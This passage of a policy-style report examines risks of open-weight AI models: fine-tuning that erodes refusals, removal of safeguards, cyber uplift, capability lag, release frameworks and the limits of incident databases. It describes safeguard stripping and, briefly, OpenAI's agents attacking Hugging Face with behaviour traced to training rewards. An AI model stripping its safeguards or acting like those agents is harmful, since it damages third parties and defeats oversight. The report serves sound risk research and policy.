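Later experiments support the finding. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 on MedQA, the medical licensing questions that Bean and colleagues used. Standard fine-tuning made the model slightly better at the new task but much worse at refusing harmful requests. In one of the paper's experiments with harmless data, the refusal rate fell to between 60.5% and 65.5%. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that the decline is larger when the new training data resemble the original safety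 training data.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews possible explanations for why later training can unintentionally disturb a model's safety training. Safety training seems to act mostly on the first few words of a reply and on a small share of the weights.

Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit overall. Safety fell in three families of medical models but consistently improved in a fourth, UltraMedical. In *TRIDENT* (2025), several models specialised in law or finance had the lowest safety scores, and legal models often offered workarounds in response to unethical requests. This doesn't show that specialisation caused the weakness, since some of these models may have had little safety training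 to begin with. *RefusalGuard* presents a way of fine-tuning that kept refusal rates high, though only the paper's own tests support it so far.

The hospital therefore has to repeat its safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, because a rising exam score doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that closed models can have the same problem, since some providers let customers fine-tune them. But the provider of a closed model can test the fine-tuned version and withdraw it.

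### Uplift: no account to close

The provider of a closed model can refuse requests, filter them, watch for patterns of misuse and ban accounts. Only the refusals are built into the weights, and a person with the right skills can train them away. A developer can supply filters alongside the model, but the user can switch them off. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

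A malicious actor doesn't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because one professional team can do it and publish the result for everyone else. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models need so much computing power that the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors. That limit may not last long. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading systems within about a year.

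In recent tests, safeguards made little difference even in unaltered models. Refusals hardly hindered AISI's staff when they tested the cyber abilities of recent open-weight models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and its safeguards didn't block work on attacks, according to The Decoder.

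A weaker open-weight model can help a criminal more than a stronger closed one, because the closed model's safeguards limit what he gets from it. Suppose a closed model could complete 60% of his tasks, but its safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, so only 6% succeed. An open-weight model that can complete 40% of them, without safeguards, is nearly seven times as useful to him. If the closed model's safeguards stopped only one attempt in three, the two models would be equally useful. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the danger from an open-weight model depends partly on how well the closed ones are protected.

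### Four months behind, or seven

The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models still matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on Epoch's index of overall ability, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July AISI published an estimate of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

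| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The overall gap widened slightly between Epoch AI's two estimates, while AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure could mean that the narrowing has stopped, but it isn't strong evidence of a change because the two institutes use different tests.

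AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.AI, matched closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against a network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it had few simulations and none included active defenders. It also warns against using its results to predict whether open-weight models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

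The newsletter Interconnects points out that standard tests run every model in the same simple set-up, rather than in the software that developers train their models to use. Models may do better or worse in real use, so the size of the gap may also be different there.

A model can still be harmful when it lags a few months behind closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An office that takes weeks to install updates is still at risk from such attacks, even though some closed model could have produced them half a year earlier.

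### Malfunction: no recall, but more inspectors

When a provider repairs a closed model, every product that uses the current version gets the repair. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish corrected weights and hope that others install them. If 20,000 products use a faulty model and 80% of them are updated, 4,000 keep the fault. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few open models, one unrepaired flaw can make them fail together.

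The developer may also be slow to learn about the fault. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem by watching early use. A company that has published weights can't watch what people do with them on their own machines, so it has to wait for someone to report the problem.

Public weights, however, let outsiders look for faults without asking permission. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model for as long as they like. They can also study its internal workings, which they can't see through a chat window. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the leading ones.

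Developers of open-weight models often keep their training data and methods private, which limits what outsiders can learn about a model's behaviour. OpenAI traced part of its agents' behaviour to rewards they had received in training, which an outsider with only the weights would have found hard to establish. Tse and colleagues also point out that inspection helps only if somebody has the skills to do it and the people running the model act on the findings.

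### Over-reliance: one vendor fewer, more links in the chain

A manager who has a clerk check 100 random accounts can estimate the error rate of one version of the model. If the vendor then changes the model without telling her, her estimate may be wrong, and the clerk may look for mistakes that the old version made. Users of GPT-4o experienced such a change in April 2025. A company that keeps its own copy of a model decides when to change it, and it can't lose the tool because a vendor withdraws it or raises the price.

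After months of good results, a clerk checks a model's work less carefully, and this happens just as much when her company runs the model itself. The model can also become out of date when tariffs change, and a company that runs its own copy has no provider to correct it. Many organisations will instead pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model for them, and the hosting company can change it.

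When the weights are public, more people may have altered the model before it reached the clerk. One company might publish the weights, a second fine-tune them for billing, and a third shrink the model to run on cheaper computers. A hosting service then runs it for the power company. They may all be in different countries. Casper and colleagues note that these long chains make it harder to establish who was accountable and easier for one participant to introduce harmful behaviour.

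Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, as Tse and colleagues describe it, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A hospital's modest fine-tuning probably wouldn't meet that test, even if it weakened the model's refusals. The original developer's conditions of use are also unreliable protection, since they are often missing from the altered copies that people upload. Tse and colleagues accept that nobody has yet settled who is responsible when a person modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

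### Safeguards that might survive release

Casper and colleagues examined the documents that accompanied ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. The documents for six families mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after someone deliberately altered it. None of the documents mentioned training models to resist such changes, releasing them in stages, or making copies traceable. The developers may have done more than they wrote down, but a hospital choosing between the models would have had little safety information to compare.

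Filtering the training data has the best evidence behind it. Developers remove dangerous material, such as detailed knowledge about biological weapons, before training, which leaves less for anyone to recover later. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. In one of these studies, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

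Casper and colleagues report that filtering didn't work when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss, and that it seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for habits such as refusing harmful requests. A model that never learned a subject can still use a textbook someone gives it. Filtering would probably do little against phishing, since a fraudulent payment demand needs the same language skills as an honest one. It may also be hard to remove knowledge of how to attack software without removing what defenders need.

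A second approach is to train models so that safeguards are harder to remove. Independent testers have repeatedly overcome these methods, and the sturdier ones tend to damage the model's general abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so this approach can at most make removal harder. Nobody knows whether it can make removal hard enough to matter.

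Staged release gives defenders time. Z.AI let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then widened access through a service it controlled, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues cite this as a good example, but three of the eight contributors to their framework work for Z.AI, and the account comes from the company's own statement. No study has measured whether the delay prevented any attacks. Epoch AI's Firefox result shows that GLM-5.3 could still do dangerous work two months after that statement.

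Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, developed the framework with Z.AI and published it in November 2026. Under the framework, developers should judge a model by the worst that a capable person could do with it after altering it. Models are sorted into green, yellow and red zones, which mean full release, restricted or staged release, and no release. A developer should set the limits lower for an open-weight model than for a closed one with the same abilities, because the developer will have fewer ways to intervene after release.

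This is sound advice, but the framework gives no numerical limits for open-weight models. It asks developers to judge their own products by weighing together the model, the likely actors, the places where people will use it and society's ability to cope. It also leaves out loss of control over AI systems, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open weights make this worse. The Hugging Face case gives some reason to doubt that. OpenAI eventually noticed what its agents were doing and stopped the tests, but a person running similar agents at home might have no monitoring.

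Zhang proposes that developers record six things about a malicious actor before they test a model: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would stop a company from looking at the results first and then choosing an actor whom its model barely helps. The idea comes from a master's project, and no one has yet shown that it leads to better release decisions.

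### Whether to publish

Supporters of open weights argue that more people can find faults, that research doesn't depend on a few companies' permission, and that poorer countries can adapt and govern the technology as well as buy it. The last point addresses a worry that the four categories miss, the concentration of power in a few firms. Open models can also help defenders directly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

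Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated. He argues that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. The disagreement is partly about measurable facts, such as how quickly hospitals and small companies fix their systems compared with how quickly criminals adopt new models. Delangue's argument is strongest for a company like his own, whose engineers could use an open-weight model during an attack, but most hospitals have no such engineers.

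The best argument for caution is that a developer can publish the weights of a closed model later but can never withdraw weights it has published. This matters more because tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, as Krueger told the Canadian parliament in February 2026. Waiting six months to publish a model that turns out to be harmless means six months of lost research and use, whereas the harm from publishing a dangerous model at once may continue for years.

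Delaying the release of a model's weights achieves much less when people can already download an equally capable model, because the release then adds little risk. The case for delay is therefore strongest for the first open-weight model that can do something dangerous, and weak for the great majority of models, which come later. During the delay, a developer can share the weights with vetted hospitals, security teams and researchers, although a leak from any of them would amount to full release.

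## What incident records show and what they miss

No one knows how often each kind of harm happens, which makes it harder to decide which models to hold back or which safeguards to pay for first. Experiments can show that a harm is possible and how it comes about, but not how common it is in ordinary use. To study how common harms are, researchers use public databases of AI incidents, which depend heavily on what journalists report.

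### How a harm gets into a database

There are three main databases of AI incidents. Editors choose the cases in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, groups news reports by the event they describe.

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could. If the power company's system wrongly lists a home for disconnection, the error is a hazard if the clerk notices it and an incident if the home loses its electricity.

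Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the three databases, removed hazards and duplicates, and were left with 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. About two-thirds appeared only in the OECD monitor. They counted each harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuit. A faulty system that hurts ten thousand people in one episode therefore counts the same as a chatbot that hurts one, so the total is a poor measure of the number of victims.

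Language models did most of the sorting and labelling. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident from its database entry and the linked articles, and had to give a word-for-word quotation for each label. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently labelled a tenth of the incidents, and a person labelled 100. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.92 between the person and Claude Opus 5.5. It was lower between the two models, at least 0.88 for the type of risk but as low as 0.66 for who had deployed the system. The researchers resolved disagreements by hand.

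These scores are good, but the person checked only about 1% of the incidents, and two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. Even a correct label reflects only what the articles reported.

One label records whether the harm came from the use the provider intended or from misuse, in terms borrowed from the EU's AI Act. As in the Act, misuse need not be malicious. It could include both a clinic that relies on a general chatbot for triage and a fraudster who clones a voice, so the label can't separate inappropriate deployment from malicious use. Harm from a chatbot that gives bad answers in its intended job counts as coming from intended use.

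Classifying incidents by type of risk is more useful. Malicious actors and misuse account for 3,828 of the incidents, or 43%, while the failures and limitations of AI systems account for 13%. The 13% understates malfunctions because false information has its own category. The 43% counts malicious use and doesn't measure uplift. For 1,706 of the malicious incidents, the records don't name an organisation that provided or deployed the AI.

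### Counts from two smaller studies

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents in which a child was harmed or plausibly could have been. These incidents come from the same three databases as the 9,001, so the two totals overlap and can't be added. Researchers labelled each incident by hand with the one failure most directly linked to the harm. The table pairs the four categories with the closest of these labels.

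| Category | Closest label for the incidents involving children | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate deployment | Violation of contextual norms, such as offering a system where it is unsuitable for children | 398 | 30% |
| Tool uplift | Malicious use | 228 | 17% |
| Malfunction | Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Over-reliance | Over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design | 146 | 11% |
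| None of the four | Mostly breaches of regulation, privacy failures and other misuse | 363 | 27% |

If these figures are roughly right, testing a model on its own would miss most of the ways children come to harm in the records. Jiao and colleagues draw that conclusion but call their findings on failures provisional, because their coders agreed only moderately. The coders had particular trouble telling improper use from malicious use, a distinction that separates two of the four categories, so some cases in the first row may belong in the second.

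In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues label this a reliability failure. They also note that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the armed response, and that a person glancing at the image might have prevented the incident. The single label leaves out this flaw in the school's procedures, which allowed an ordinary detection error to lead to a child being handcuffed.

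Ibrahim and colleagues looked for over-reliance in 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, dated 2015 to 2025. An entry counted only if three language models all classified it as a case of people relying on an AI system without adequate checking. One of the researchers then validated the models' ratings. The number of such incidents rose as AI spread, while they remained a steady presence among all reported incidents. The rise alone is poor evidence that people are becoming more careless, because more use and more reporting would also produce it.

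The two studies also measure different things. Jiao and colleagues include chatbots designed to seem human, while Ibrahim and colleagues include every kind of AI system and ask whether somebody failed to check it. News reports seldom describe how carefully a person checked, so Ibrahim and colleagues often have to infer the answer.

### Fifty records and ten records

If one kind of harm happens 100 times in a year and half of the cases reach a database, while another happens 1,000 times and 1% do, the database will hold 50 cases of the first and 10 of the second.

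| Kind of harm | Cases that happen | Share that reaches a database | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Private | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Private, a year later, after more press interest | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

The first kind of harm appears five times as common as the second in the records, but it is actually a tenth as common. This 50-fold error equals the ratio between the two reporting rates. In the last row, the number of records doubles while the number of harms stays the same.

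Nobody knows the true reporting rates for the four categories, but they probably differ widely. Victims of crime may go to the police, a bank or a newspaper. A fake sexual image is itself evidence that somebody used AI, while a phishing email usually carries no such evidence, so databases probably record faked pictures and voices more fully than fraudulent text. A malfunction often leaves a log, and a serious one may affect another company that has a strong reason to report it, as Hugging Face did.

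Bad advice from an unsuitable chatbot leaves much less evidence. A woman with worsening asthma might ask a chatbot what to do, wait two days as it suggests and arrive at hospital very ill. Severe attacks also happen without chatbots, so her doctors have no reason to look for the conversation unless she mentions it, and she may not connect it to her attack. In the bromide case, the doctors knew about the chatbot but still didn't have the conversation. The provider may still have it, but doesn't know that the user went to hospital.

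A slow loss of skill is harder still to record, because nobody can name the day on which a clerk stopped being able to spot a wrong disconnection, and the first event a journalist could report might come years later. Even among recorded incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues could date the start of the harm in only 4,276 of 9,001. Where they knew both dates, the database's date was typically 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of these incidents the delay was more than 485 days. Jiao and colleagues found that sexualised images were the most common harm to children in their data, but warn against concluding that such images outweigh emotional dependence, which builds up in private.

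Severe harms are more likely to attract attention, so incident databases probably capture deaths that lead to lawsuits. They are much less likely to capture a death that looks natural, such as one from an asthma attack treated too late.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies could fill some of these gaps, since they hold the logs and receive the complaints. In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the incident records with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For the 1,901 incidents with suitable filings before and after the event, they checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk in either.

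| Type of harm | Incidents | Type of risk disclosed before or after |
|---|---|---|
| System failures: security flaws, false information, unreliable performance | 796 | 67% |
| Social system harms: damage to public information, disinformation and surveillance, concentration of power | 169 | 2% |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already listed "harmful content" among the risks of AI. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. Alphabet's filings didn't mention that type of harm before or after.

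The 50% figure counts even very general mentions, so it favors the companies. In a sample of matches that the researchers checked, almost half rested on a broad sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

The 2% figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad groups instead of 24 types, the undisclosed share fell from 98% to 58% for social system harms and stayed at 33% for system failures, which left a smaller gap.

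Of the four categories, companies disclose malfunctions best, since an unreliable product can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. They disclose over-reliance less well. Tesla's filings warn about accidents involving its driver-assistance features, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap left this type of risk largely undisclosed for their chatbots. Fraud went unmentioned in 42% of cases, even though it is a crime with obvious victims. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because the loss falls on the person deceived and the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

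A company that leaves an incident out of its filings isn't necessarily doing anything wrong, because a harm can be terrible for one family and still be too small to matter to investors in a company of Alphabet's size. Disclosure has also improved, and the undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies seldom seem to have learned from their own incidents. Only 6% of new disclosures followed an incident of the same type at the same company in the previous year, and most appeared at around the same time, after ChatGPT's release.

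The matched incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Malicious use makes up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, because so many of those cases have no identifiable company behind the AI. The sample excludes companies that don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the filings except Alphabet.

### What experts worry about

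Incident records can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so governments also ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

When experts named the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most extreme form of malicious use, which was more than chose any other risk. Experts put the chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21% if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks as a concern but twentieth for severity.

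That difference may arise partly because everyone could name any risk as a concern, but experts rated severity only in fields they knew. Saeri and colleagues add that the severity scale may suit attacks better than gradual change, since a million deaths from a weapon are easier to picture than the same number from years of unchecked decisions. The low severity rank therefore doesn't settle how much over-reliance matters, and experts did rate health care as highly vulnerable to it.

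The percentages are informed beliefs. Specialists in a danger tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than people with good forecasting records, and experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts have probably also read about the same well-publicised incidents that the databases record, so the survey probably misses some of what the databases miss.

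### What better records would need

Estimating how often models cause harm requires usage figures as well as incident counts. If the reports were complete, ten failures among a thousand users would be alarming, while ten among 700 million would be remarkably few. Providers know how many people use their products and roughly what for, but the incident databases don't include this information.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases a database has missed by comparing it with another. Suppose one database lists 60 cases of some harm, a second lists 50, and 30 appear in both. The second includes half of the first one's cases, so it probably includes about half of all cases, which would make the total about 100. This method, which ecologists use to count fish, assumes the lists are independent and every case has a similar chance of appearing. Neither assumption is true here, because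 all three databases rely on the press, and harm in a private conversation has almost no chance of appearing in any of them. The estimate would cover only the kind of harm that journalists can see.

Finding the cases that incident records miss requires surveys or tests. A hospital could ask a random sample of emergency patients whether they had consulted a chatbot and, with their consent, keep a copy of the conversation. If 20 of 2,000 patients had delayed care on a chatbot's advice, the hospital could expect about 500 such cases a year among 50,000 patients. Regularly testing the clerk without her list would show roughly when any loss of skill occurred. Both the survey and the tests would cost money, and the hospital's survey records would be very sensitive.

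Each entry should also allow for several causes and state who could have checked the output. For malicious use, it should describe what the person could have done without the model, if investigators can determine this. Without that information, even a large database may not show how much models help malicious actors.

Compulsory reporting would help with harms that companies know about. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but do not have to make the reports public. Publication can change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues give the example of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But reporting duties would do little about harms that companies never hear about, and might discourage them from looking.

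Until such records exist, the present ones are best for learning how harms happen. One well-documented case can prove that a safeguard failed and suggest how to repair it, and hundreds can reveal a pattern that no company would notice alone. The counts also set a minimum, since journalists find only some of the harms that occur. They can't be used to rank the four categories by frequency, because a category may have few records when its victims don't know what happened to them.
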